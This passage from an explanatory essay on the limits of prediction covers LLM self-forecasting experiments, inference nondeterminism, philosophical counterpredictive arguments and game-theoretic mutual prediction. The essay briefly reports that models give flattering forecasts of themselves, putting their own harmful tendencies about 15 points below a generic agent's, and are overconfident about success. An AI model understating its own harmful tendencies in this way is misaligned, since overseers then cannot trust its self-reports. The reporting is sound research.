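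Other experiments support privileged access less strongly. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to say whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved, even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. However, the researchers do not claim that the models used privileged access, and a model could also improve by learning how such edits affect models in general.

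In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models similar questions. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models said no.

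Raw accuracy can mislead when a model forecasts whether an edit will change its answer. A model that changes its answer after only 5 per cent of edits can score 95 per cent by always forecasting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how far a model beats a simple rule like this. Training raised this score for all three models they trained, but the models were not consistently better than others at forecasting their own behaviour. Qwen, the stronger forecaster, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Models did have an advantage in forecasting themselves when they paired Qwen with another model on one task.

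### One answer and a general tendency

All of these forecasts concern particular prompts. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) instead asked models to forecast their general tendencies. For example, a model might forecast how often it abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, for each of many school and university subjects. They tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks and measured the correlation between forecast and actual rates, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

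| What produced the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Forecasts were therefore no less accurate when the question didn't ask the model about itself, and averaging what other models did gave the most accurate forecasts. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the forecasts more flattering. On tasks where a high rate is harmful, models shown only the description put their own rate about 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent.

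On some tasks, nearly all the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so the low correlations can't be explained by all models behaving alike. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of fine-tuning used in *Looking Inward*. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in forecasting properties of single answers from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, where always guessing the most common value would score 43.2. The correlation for its forecasts of its own tendencies from a description barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Training can thus teach a model to forecast its next answer without teaching it to forecast how it usually behaves. The improvement leaves open whether forecasting single answers requires privileged access.

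### Forecasting success

A model may also have to forecast whether it will succeed at a task before it tries. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, though most separated their successes from their failures better than chance. Both can be true of the same model. If it forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success on every task it goes on to complete and 80 per cent on every task it goes on to fail, it ranks the tasks perfectly but is still far too confident about the ones it fails.

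Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the tasks apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models grew more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length did no better than others. Some models became less overconfident when shown their earlier failures, and these models then made better decisions about which tasks to attempt. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports systematic overconfidence in agents that use tools over many steps.

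A model could predict its answer word for word and still be wrong about whether that answer is correct. If it rates a wrong answer as correct, a perfect simulation of itself will repeat the mistake without lowering its confidence. Overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that a model can't predict what it will do.

### Running an identical copy

A more direct way to forecast a model's answer is to give the prompt to an identical copy. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Above zero, the copy must also draw the same random numbers. Otherwise, it can only be used to estimate how likely each answer is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the copy should give the same answer every time, although in practice it sometimes doesn't.

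The reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can change which token ranks first when two have nearly equal scores. Every later token then follows a different text, so the answers can end up very different.

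According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argue that batching often causes the differences users see. The calculation can be exactly repeatable for any given batch, but users can't control which batch a request joins. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports another cause. Its experiments sent every request alone, but the results still diverged because the server sometimes reused stored work from an earlier request and so divided the calculation differently.

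*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's public service, generated with the random seed fixed, rarely diverged, and did so mostly at a small number of token positions. This fits the finding in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) that a token's probability hardly varies between runs when it is close to 0 or 1, but varies significantly when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Rare divergences can still matter, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero.

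Engineers can remove this obstacle with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Such software has produced outputs identical to the last bit, as *Stochastic CHAOS* also reports. A copy of the model with the same prompt, settings and order of arithmetic then forecasts the answer exactly, but on the same hardware it takes as long as the original. Faster hardware could produce the forecast sooner, but it might add the numbers in a different order, which could change the answer.

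### How soon the answer stops changing

Forecasting an answer with less computation than it takes to produce it requires a shortcut, and some experiments measure how often one exists. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They also made it answer before any reasoning, which serves as a quick forecast of the final answer.

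Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, changed its answer while reasoning in only 32 per cent of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. It wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. It made no lasting change on about half of the multiple-choice questions, and almost never changed its choice of software tool. Brief flips were common on multiple-choice and numerical questions, at about three per chain of reasoning, so Datta and colleagues smoothed them out to find the lasting changes. Rules for stopping the reasoning early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by only 2 per cent.

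This is evidence against the claim that nobody can know a decision without simulating the whole process behind it. One could object that if the answer never changes, the model had already decided and the rest of the text was not part of deciding. If so, the decision process was short for those queries, and the length of the text is no reason to think the decision was hard to predict. The objection is weaker where the answer does change, because there the reasoning affects the answer and the quick forecast can be wrong.

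An outsider may be able to learn something about a model's answer well before the model finishes reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. After the first few tokens of reasoning, the classifiers could detect a signal of whether the final answer would be correct, though not what the answer would be.

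### Which failures a theorem would predict

Undecidability doesn't explain any of these failures. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and its answer has a maximum length, so anyone with the model and enough time can find its answer to a given prompt by running it.

Lloyd's time bound is more relevant, because a user can ask a model to do almost any calculation that fits in the conversation, and no quick method is likely to predict all the results. Strictly, the bound applies to problems of unlimited length, whereas each model has a maximum prompt length. But it suggests that forecasting will be difficult when an answer needs many steps and the forecaster has only a few. The failures on long outputs in *Looking Inward* fit this pattern, but a lack of suitable training could also explain them, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

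One way to separate them is to give the forecaster more time. When Blandfort and Pawar turned on reasoning in three leading models, two forecast their own rates better from the exact questions. Their forecasts about AI agents in general improved similarly, so the extra time seems to have helped them analyse the questions without adding self-knowledge. Averaging other models' measured rates was a quick method that gave better forecasts. Since the answers did not depend on the forecasts, a model given those rates could have used the same average to forecast itself. The models scored worse than this average because of limits in their information and training.

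Fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, which looks more like the diagonal argument. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. In one experiment, training shifted Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to answer yes about five times as far as Gemma-4-31B's, and Llama's forecasts partly described its behaviour before training. But training does not reverse each forecast as CONTRARY would. Gemma barely changed, and its forecasts nearly matched its new behaviour after a single round.

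Blandfort and Pawar propose a further test in which the model first writes its answer to a question and then turns that answer into a forecast. If its forecasts improved sharply, that would mean the model could simulate itself but did not do so unprompted. If they stayed poor, the problem would be in estimating an overall rate from single answers, or in reporting that rate honestly.

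## Predicting an agent that learns the prediction

In the experiments on language models, the model never saw its forecast when it answered. Forecasts about people, however, often reach them. Voters read polls, and depositors hear rumours that their bank is about to fail. Such a forecast influences what people do next, and their response can make it false.

### A device that reverses every forecast

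Rummens and Cuypers reduce the problem to a few steps. At time t0, somebody asks a predictor whether an agent will choose 0 or 1 at a later time t2. The predictor must write its prediction P on a slip of paper at time t1, between t0 and t2. The prediction is right if it matches the agent's choice A, so that P = A. Suppose the agent reads the slip before choosing and always does the opposite, so that A = not-P. The predictor would then be right only if P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

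The agent can be very simple. This program is enough:

```
read P
print 1 - P
```

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes green when given the prediction "red" and red when given the prediction "green". The box is a counterpredictive agent, which means it does the opposite of any prediction it receives about its own action. It is compatible with determinism, the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. In fact, the box needs parts that behave reliably, because a loose wire would sometimes let a prediction come true.

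The course of events also stays determined. Suppose, as Rummens and Cuypers do, that a predictor that finds no solution always writes 0. The program then prints 1, and anyone who knows the rule, including the predictor, can work this out beforehand. The predictor can't write 1 on the slip, because the program would then print 0, but it can write 1 in a notebook that the program doesn't read. The limit therefore applies to what the predictor can announce to the agent, and not necessarily to what it can know.

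More knowledge doesn't help the predictor, because even with a complete blueprint of the box it can only foresee that its announcement will be wrong. Extra speed helps only if the predictor may keep changing the slip until the last moment. It could then write 0, foresee that the box will answer 1, change the slip to 1, foresee the answer 0, and so on, and win by making the final change too late for the box to react. But a prediction that arrives when the light is already coming on is hardly a forecast, so Rummens and Cuypers fix t1 early enough for the agent to respond. Extra speed then gains nothing, because the predictor can still write only 0 or 1, and both are wrong.

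### MacKay, Scriven, and Lewis and Richardson

The argument came out of a debate about the brain. Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a free choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even if her brain is deterministic. Takács recounts a 1967 version in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. A computer predicts what someone will do from all the relevant facts about her brain, gathered without disturbing it. If she learns the prediction, her brain is no longer in the state the computer used to calculate it, so the prediction may no longer hold.

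This argument shows only that learning a prediction may change someone's choice, because a change in her brain need not change what she chooses. Takács extends the argument to claim that nobody can predict himself. In the example, Peter's brain calculates his decision, he reads the result on a monitor, and the new information puts his brain into a new state that leads to a new decision. But the new decision can be the same as the old one. If Peter reads that he will have coffee, and he likes coffee, he will probably have coffee. Logic doesn't force a change either. If a complete description of Peter and his surroundings already implies that he will read the monitor and then have coffee, adding the true statement "Peter will have coffee" to the description cannot cancel the implication.

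MacKay had another reason for thinking that predictions fail. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he counted a prediction of someone's action as true only if it would hold whether or not anyone told her about it, and whether or not she believed it. By this standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false, which is what MacKay intended. Rummens and Cuypers find the standard implausible because it requires the future to be independent of events that help to cause it. Suppose a man tells a friend that she will catch the last train, and she believes him, hurries and catches it. His prediction was true, even if she would have missed the train had he kept quiet.

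In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) focused on the chooser's motive rather than the disturbance. He began with self-defeating predictions in sociology, such as George Gallup's forecast that Thomas Dewey would win the American presidential election of 1948, which Dewey lost. Scriven argued that such failures don't depend on publication, because people can defeat an unpublished forecast if they can work it out for themselves. Suppose a chooser knows what information a predictor has about her, has time to calculate what follows from it, and cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. If the information implied that she would pick a particular option, she would discover this and pick another. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none. This argument is more ambitious than the one about the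 slip of paper, because it applies even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret.

Scriven also says that the predictor can win if the chooser is mistaken about what the predictor knows. There is also a limit on how many predictors a chooser can defeat at once, since a chooser with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different forecasts. If a box must flash either red or green, and one forecaster predicts red while another predicts green, one of them will be right.

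In 1966, David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument. According to the abstract in *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, Scriven assumes that both sides can have time to finish their calculations. Suppose the chooser needs a thousand steps to copy the predictor's calculation and one more to reverse the result. A predictor who follows her reasoning step by step needs all 1,001 steps, but the calculation she copied was the predictor's own, which was supposed to take a thousand. If each follows the other's reasoning in full, they cannot both finish. Lewis and Richardson conclude that any failure of prediction comes from a limit on how much the predictor can calculate, which a bigger computer could in principle remove, and that Scriven has found nothing essentially unpredictable about people.

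Their objection works against Scriven's version but doesn't apply to the box, because the box reads the forecast instead of calculating it. The box has a different weakness: a predictor who may keep the forecast private can easily predict what it will do. Much of the later disagreement comes from treating the two versions as one.

### What the failure shows

Rummens and Cuypers attribute the failure to the predictor being embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it predicts. An observer outside the universe, like the all-knowing intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, would have three unknowns: what the predictor will write (P), what the agent will do (A), and the observer's own forecast (P*). The past and the laws of nature fix P and A, and the observer sets P* equal to A. An embedded predictor has only two unknowns, because P is its own forecast. The past and the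 laws already fix both, so P = A is an extra condition that the world may not satisfy. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position from inside the universe because their calculations have almost no effect on Jupiter.

The contrast between inside and outside is better described as one between forecasts that influence the choice and forecasts that don't. A woman in the next room who knows the rule for the slip can seal the correct forecast in an envelope, though she is as much inside the universe as the box is. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, largely accepts that the original contrast isn't quite right. He says a prediction doesn't cause the trouble just by being a physical event, because an embedded predictor can hold the correct forecast in its memory and merely be unable to reveal it. He also admits that the idea of an external predictor is poorly defined,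 and that this is probably a good reason to drop it.

Ismael starts from a different puzzle. If determinism is true, it seems that someone inside the universe who knew its past state and its laws could predict everything, including the box. She answered in 2019 that nobody inside the universe could have the necessary information. In Newton's physics, even a long list of particles does not settle what happens next, because an object missing from the list might exert a force. The predictor would also have to know that the list is complete, which observing particular things cannot establish. The difficulty is clearer in special relativity, where nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the predictor must speak at 11:59 and the box flashes at noon. A burst of radiation that starts 30 light-seconds away at 11:59 will reach the box half a minute before noon, but no predictor beside the box could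 have known of it at 11:59.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict everything, but it doesn't explain why predictors fail with the box. In practice we can be as sure as we are of anything that the two-line program will print 1 when it reads 0, without surveying the distant universe. Dorst makes a related objection in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. Someone who cannot *know* the complete state of the universe might still guess it correctly, and guess the laws too. If she then calculates what the box will do and feeds it her prediction, the prediction must be wrong. A limit on knowledge doesn't explain why she couldn't have guessed right.

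Dorst therefore defends a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later gave up. It relies on the view, named after David Hume, that laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens, rather than governing events. Dorst compares such a law to a melody, which depends on all of its notes, including those the musicians have yet to play. The forecast and the box's response are among the events that the law summarises, so a predictor who uses a supposed law to produce a false forecast has helped to make it untrue that this was the law. Dorst acknowledges that the explanation works only if the future does not yet exist, a view that is hard to reconcile with relativity.

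Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that the box does not require us to rule out a perfect predictor. They give the example of someone who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and adds that, because you hear this, you will choose not to have eggs. The claim contradicts itself, so we don't need a theory of physical law to see why it is never true. They also point out that the same problem would arise without determinism if a being received reports from the future and passed them on to the box.

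Dorst replies that it is still mysterious why a guess about the past must fail because of a machine that somebody switches on later. In his example, Avi has guessed the past state of the universe and its laws. Her colleague Trey plans to build a box, use her guess to calculate what it will do, and feed it the answer. When Avi hears of the plan, she should lose confidence in her guess, and a new guess would do no better if Trey treated it the same way. But there is an ordinary explanation. If her guess is right, Trey will make a mistake, abandon the plan or build a faulty box, so evidence that none of this will happen is evidence that she guessed wrong. Later events are often evidence about earlier ones, as when a ship's safe arrival shows that it did not leave port with a large hole in its hull. Garrett and Joaquin's answer seems sufficient, and the box gives us little reason to prefer one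 account of laws to another.

Victor Gijsbers traces the problem to Turing. As Takács reports his argument, a system that can run the procedure for predicting it can also do the opposite of what the procedure predicts, even if nobody announces the prediction. A predictor outside the universe who used the same procedure would also fail. This argument fits Scriven's version, in which the chooser copies the predictor much as CONTRARY contains HALTS, but it doesn't fit the box. Rummens replies that some examples of the paradox are fully decidable, and the two-line program is one, since it always stops and anyone can list what it does with each input. The box and CONTRARY both do the opposite of the prediction, but uncomputability arises only when we ask for a single method that is right about every program. Takács nevertheless takes Gijsbers's argument to prove that no deterministic system can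 be predicted, even by an omniscient predictor, although a pocket calculator is deterministic and can be predicted.

### Whether this supports free will

Even if determinism is true, a person who hears a forecast of her behaviour need not carry it out against her wishes. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks the reader to imagine adopting a policy of acting against every announced prediction, and expects most people to agree that nothing would stop them from following it. Deterministic laws would not stop them either, since those laws allow the box with two lights to do the same.

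Takács defines "scientific determinism" as the doctrine that a predictor could in principle calculate every event in advance, takes the paradox to refute it, and concludes that the greatest obstacle to free will has been removed. The box shows that nobody can announce every event beforehand to everyone concerned. But most people who see determinism as a threat to freedom are worried that the past leaves only one future open, and the box does not rule that out. Scriven had already written that his theorem refutes determinism if determinism means predictability in principle, but he preferred a definition under which we can explain a choice afterwards.

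Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, go further and identify free will with behaviour that no program can compute. They use a diagonal argument like the one about CONTRARY to show that no algorithm can predict every agent. They conclude that free choices come from a part of the agent outside physics, and that ordinary machines cannot have free will. However, the agent that the algorithm fails to predict in their proof is itself a program, made by adding a reversal to the algorithm. If a computer can run the algorithm, it can run this program too, so the proof cannot show that people have something computers lack.

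Their own example also counts against the identification. They score free will from 0 to 1 by how far someone follows her understanding of what is right rather than her impulses. A "Saint" who scores 1 is as free as their theory allows, but she always does the good thing, so anyone who knows what is good can predict her.

Rummens and Cuypers argue that being unpredictable in this way is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. Nobody need attribute free will to a machine that reverses predictions, and a person can freely do what was predicted. If somebody predicts that a man will help his neighbour mend a shed, and he sees no good reason not to, he helps freely and the prediction comes true. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that the ability to accept or reject a prediction for reasons may matter to freedom. People may, for example, reject a prediction on learning that the person who made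 it is trying to manipulate them. The paper calls this ability "take-it-or-leave-it control", and it is compatible with determinism. A philosopher who thinks that freedom requires an open future will answer that the past determined the rejection too, and the paradox doesn't refute that answer.

Ismael thinks that our ability to defy any forecast is a better explanation of why we feel free than Lloyd's argument about computation. Someone who had a shortcut for finding out her own decision could still use the result to decide otherwise, so the feeling cannot depend on there being no shortcut. This is right about a person who is willing to defy the forecast, but for someone with no such wish, like Lloyd with his usual lunch, the shortcut would predict correctly.

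### Forecasts that come true after an announcement

An announced forecast succeeds if it allows for its own effect. If f(P) is what the agent does after hearing the prediction P, then a self-consistent prediction is one for which P = f(P), which mathematicians call a fixed point of f. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of a fatalist who always does what he hears he will do, so every prediction about him is self-consistent. They consider this case exceptional and say that equations of the form P = f(P) generally have no solution.

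Announcing a forecast to an agent rules out a correct forecast only if the agent reacts in a particular way. With two options, there are four ways to react to an announcement: always choose 0, always choose 1, do what the forecast says, or do the reverse. Only the last has no self-consistent prediction, meaning one that is correct once announced. With n options, the share of possible reactions that have none is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25 per cent for two options, about 30 per cent for three, and never more than 37 per cent. Real agents do not pick their reactions at random, so these figures don't tell us how often announced forecasts will fail.

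The prospects are better still when the forecast is a quantity. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a published forecast of something like a price can still come true, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election polls. Social scientists had worried that publishing a forecast must always spoil it. Both results rely on L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a simpler argument works for a single number, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Suppose that the actual share f(p) changes continuously with the announced share p, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the result jump. The result cannot be lower than an announced share of 0 or higher than an announced share of 1, so for some p from 0 to 1 the result must equal the forecast. Brouwer's theorem extends this to several quantities at once.

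Suppose, for example, that some supporters stay at home when their candidate seems to be far ahead, so that announcing a share p produces an actual share of 0.8 − 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast satisfies

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.533.

The candidate gets 53.3 per cent if the pollster announces 53.3 per cent, but only 50 if she announces 60. If she then corrects her forecast to 50, the result is 55. Each further correction halves the error and reverses its direction, giving 52.5, then 53.75, and so on towards 53.3. If she knows how voters react, she can calculate 53.3 without publishing the earlier forecasts.

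That condition is hard to meet. The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but to find it the pollster needs to know how people react to forecasts, and past polls may give only a rough idea of that. Repeatedly correcting the forecast to match the result doesn't always work either. If announcing p produces 1 − p, the corrections alternate between 70 and 30 per cent forever, although a forecast of 50 per cent would have come true.

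Scriven argues that a determined rebel can falsify a forecast of how often she will choose something as easily as a forecast of a single choice. If the predictor concludes that she will choose from the first half of her options r per cent of the time, she can do so 100 − r per cent of the time instead. But this strategy fails when the forecast is 50 per cent, because she then does exactly what was predicted. To falsify every forecast, her response must jump at some point as the forecast varies. For example, she could choose from the first half 80 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 or less, and 20 per cent of the time when it is higher.

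The yes-or-no box works for the same reason. Its reaction jumps from 1 to 0, skipping any value at which the forecast could match the result. A single agent can easily have such a rule. A jump like this is probably rarer in a large population, because people differ in how high a poll must be before they change their plans, so the total changes gradually.

Votes come in whole numbers, so an exact forecast may be impossible even for a large population. With 1,000 voters who react as above, and any half vote rounded up, announcing 533 votes produces 534, announcing 534 produces 533, and no whole number is exactly right. The pollster can still come within one vote, and a forecast with a margin of error of one percentage point will succeed. A forecast about the box, however, can succeed only if its margin of error is wide enough to include both answers.

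There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. If depositors withdraw their money when they hear that a bank will fail, and leave it there when they hear that the bank is safe, either announcement would come true. Accuracy then gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one, and the choice of announcement partly determines what happens. In a simple example from Ismael, someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, and whatever it displays is correct. Ismael suggests that a decision is a similar kind of self-fulfilling prediction, in which we are free to choose the answer because no answer would be false.

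### Wolpert's limit on inference

Ismael also considers asking the machine whether it is about to display the answer "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the correct answer was "no". In 2008 David Wolpert made this observation the basis of a mathematical theory of what one part of a universe can learn about another.

Wolpert describes an inference device by its setup and its conclusion. The setup is like a dial that selects a yes-or-no question, and the conclusion is like a lamp that answers it, on for yes and off for no. The device can infer a fact about the world if, for each value the fact might have, some dial setting selects the question of whether it has that value, and the lamp gives the right answer in every possible history with that setting. It follows that no device can infer the opposite of its own lamp's state.

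Two devices cannot each infer the other's conclusion if their setups are independent, meaning that every setting of one dial can occur together with every setting of the other. To prove this theorem, suppose that they can. Device 1 must then have a setting for the question "Is lamp 2 on?", at which lamp 1 always matches lamp 2. Device 2 must have a setting for the question "Is lamp 1 off?", at which lamp 2 is always the opposite of lamp 1. Since the dials are independent, both settings occur together in some possible history. In that history the lamps must both match and differ, which is impossible.

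The proof does not depend on the devices' computing power or on the laws being deterministic. Faster or better-informed devices would not avoid the contradiction. The proof does not depend on time either, so it applies to devices that observe or remember each other as well as to devices that predict.

The other assumptions are strong. Each device must always answer yes or no, be right every time, and be able to handle both forms of the question. If a device may leave its lamp in a third state for "don't know", or may occasionally be wrong, this proof no longer applies. The theorem also allows one device to infer the other, but not both to infer each other. And it requires the dials to be independent. If a rod connects them, so that both devices always ask whether the other lamp is on or both ask whether it is off, both can be right every time, with lamps that match in the first case and differ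 in the second.

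## Two agents that try to predict each other

Wolpert's contradiction, in which one lamp must match a second and the second must differ from the first, also arises in the game of matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine that the players are two programs with unlimited computing power, each of which has the other's source code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a pair can exist.

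The obvious way to win is to run the opponent's program and respond to its move:

```
MATCH:
    c = RUN(DIFFER)
    play c

DIFFER:
    c = RUN(MATCH)
    play the opposite of c
```

Neither program ever makes a move, because MATCH starts a copy of DIFFER, which starts a copy of MATCH, and so on, much as DECIDE did when it tried to simulate itself. An outsider who reads both programs can see that neither will halt, so whether they halt is decidable for this pair.

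Two deterministic programs cannot both succeed, whatever method they use. If each correctly predicted the other, the coins would have to match and also differ, as Wolpert's lamps would.

One agent can predict the other if it has more time. Suppose that MATCH stops its simulation after 1,000 steps and plays heads if it has no answer by then, while DIFFER has a limit of 10,000 steps. DIFFER can simulate MATCH until MATCH plays heads, which takes about 3,000 steps if simulating a program is three times slower than running it directly. DIFFER then plays tails and wins. MATCH can't finish simulating DIFFER in 1,000 steps.

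### Binmore's argument about perfect rationality

Game theory often assumes that players are perfectly rational, meaning that each predicts what the others will do and chooses the best reply. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Ken Binmore (1987) questions whether any machine could do this. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he imagines the players exchanging complete descriptions of themselves before the game. A universal Turing machine could use these descriptions to predict its opponents, but it could not predict them perfectly while also taking part in the game. Binmore concludes that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

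The argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program D reads a description of any opponent, always finishes, and gives the best reply to whatever that opponent will play. An opponent can run D on the opponent's own description, see which side D will choose, and play the side that beats it. D's choice is then not the best reply, so no program is perfectly rational in this sense against every opponent.

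Randomizing does not solve D's problem. Suppose D wants the coins to match and plays heads with probability p. If p is at most 1/2, the opponent plays heads for certain, so D should have done the same. If p is greater than 1/2, the opponent plays tails, so D should have played tails.

Like the halting theorem, this argument rules out only a universal procedure. D can still predict many opponents, such as a program that always plays heads. The economist David Canning showed in 1992 that, for many games, the players can be restricted to a class of procedures within which a best one exists. When a game has several equilibria, however, the restriction has to include a rule for choosing among them, so the players have partly agreed how to play before they start.

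More computing power does not remove the problem either. Fallenstein and colleagues consider giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts. A machine with this device can predict any ordinary program, but it cannot in general predict another machine that has one.

### Learning an opponent's strategy

People rarely have their opponent's source code, but they may play the same opponent many times and learn from experience. Economists often model such a player as starting with a prior belief, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the opponent might use. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or the probability of each move, after every possible history of play. The player updates her belief by Bayes's theorem after each round and always chooses the best reply to it.

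In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two players can both learn to predict the course of play if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy that the other actually uses. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on the prior a "grain of truth".

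A grain of truth requires only that the player give her opponent's true strategy some positive probability, and one in a billion is enough. But no prior allows her to learn every strategy. For any rule that forecasts an opponent's next move, there is a strategy that plays heads when the rule gives heads a probability of a half or less, and tails otherwise. The forecast probability is then wrong by at least a half in every round.

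Players could avoid this difficulty by considering only some strategies, provided that their own best replies are among them. Finding a large class of strategies with this property is called the grain-of-truth problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the best reply is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, some best replies fall outside the class.

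### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this trouble is widespread. A 1996 version of the paper illustrated it with matching pennies. Suppose each player gives some probability to each of three strategies the other might use: always playing heads, always playing tails, or tossing a fair coin every day. None of these strategies is a best reply to that belief, because a player who might discover that her opponent always plays heads should be ready to exploit that.

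One best reply for the player who wants to match is to copy the opponent's first move every day from then on. The other player can play the opposite of her first move every day. Suppose both start with heads. From the second day, the matcher plays heads and her opponent plays tails, so she loses every time. Once she has seen both a head and a tail, she is certain that he is tossing a coin. No run of tails will change her mind, because she gave no weight to the strategy he is using. She thinks either move is as good as the other, so she has no reason to stop playing heads.

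Nachbar's theorem concerns any set of strategies that meets conditions he calls neutrality. Roughly, the set must not depend on the payoffs, must treat the two players alike, and must stay the same when the moves are relabelled, so that a player who can learn a strategy can also learn it with heads and tails exchanged. Having more moves available must not shrink the set. For each randomising strategy in the set, there must also be a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising strategy might have made. Sets defined by a standard limit on complexity usually meet these conditions, including the set of all strategies that a program can carry out.

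According to the theorem, no belief lets a player both learn to predict every strategy in such a set and find a best reply within it. This holds for sufficiently impatient players in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant move, one that is never worse than the alternatives. In matching pennies and some other games, it holds however patient the players are.

For matching pennies, the proof starts with any deterministic strategy s for the player who wants to match. The strategy that always plays the opposite of s beats it every day, and by neutrality, the opponent's set includes this strategy. If the matcher can learn to predict every strategy in that set, she would learn to predict this one and foresee that continuing with s means losing every day. So s is not a best reply to her belief. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomising strategy is a best reply only if every deterministic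 strategy it might follow is also a best reply.

There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so a player can give positive probability to every computable strategy, meaning one that a program can carry out, and can learn to predict any of them. But Nachbar's theorem implies that her best reply to that belief is not computable. If both players hold such beliefs and choose best replies, each uses a strategy that the other's beliefs may have left out. The theorem holds even if the players have unlimited ability to calculate.

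Even when a class contains a best reply to each of its members, finding one may take a more powerful machine. Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* gives the example of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, finite memory. Every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out has a best reply that a finite automaton can also carry out, but there may be no finite automaton that can work out which reply is best, although a Turing machine always can.

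Nachbar's result shows only that an open mind and best replies do not guarantee that players will predict each other, and he does not claim that they will usually fail. He later generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that would be optimal to play, rather than every strategy in the set. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games Nachbar covers, including coordination games, where players benefit from matching choices.

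### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's argument restricts which strategies players think possible. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) shows that prediction fails whatever the players believe and however they learn, but it needs a stronger assumption about payoffs.

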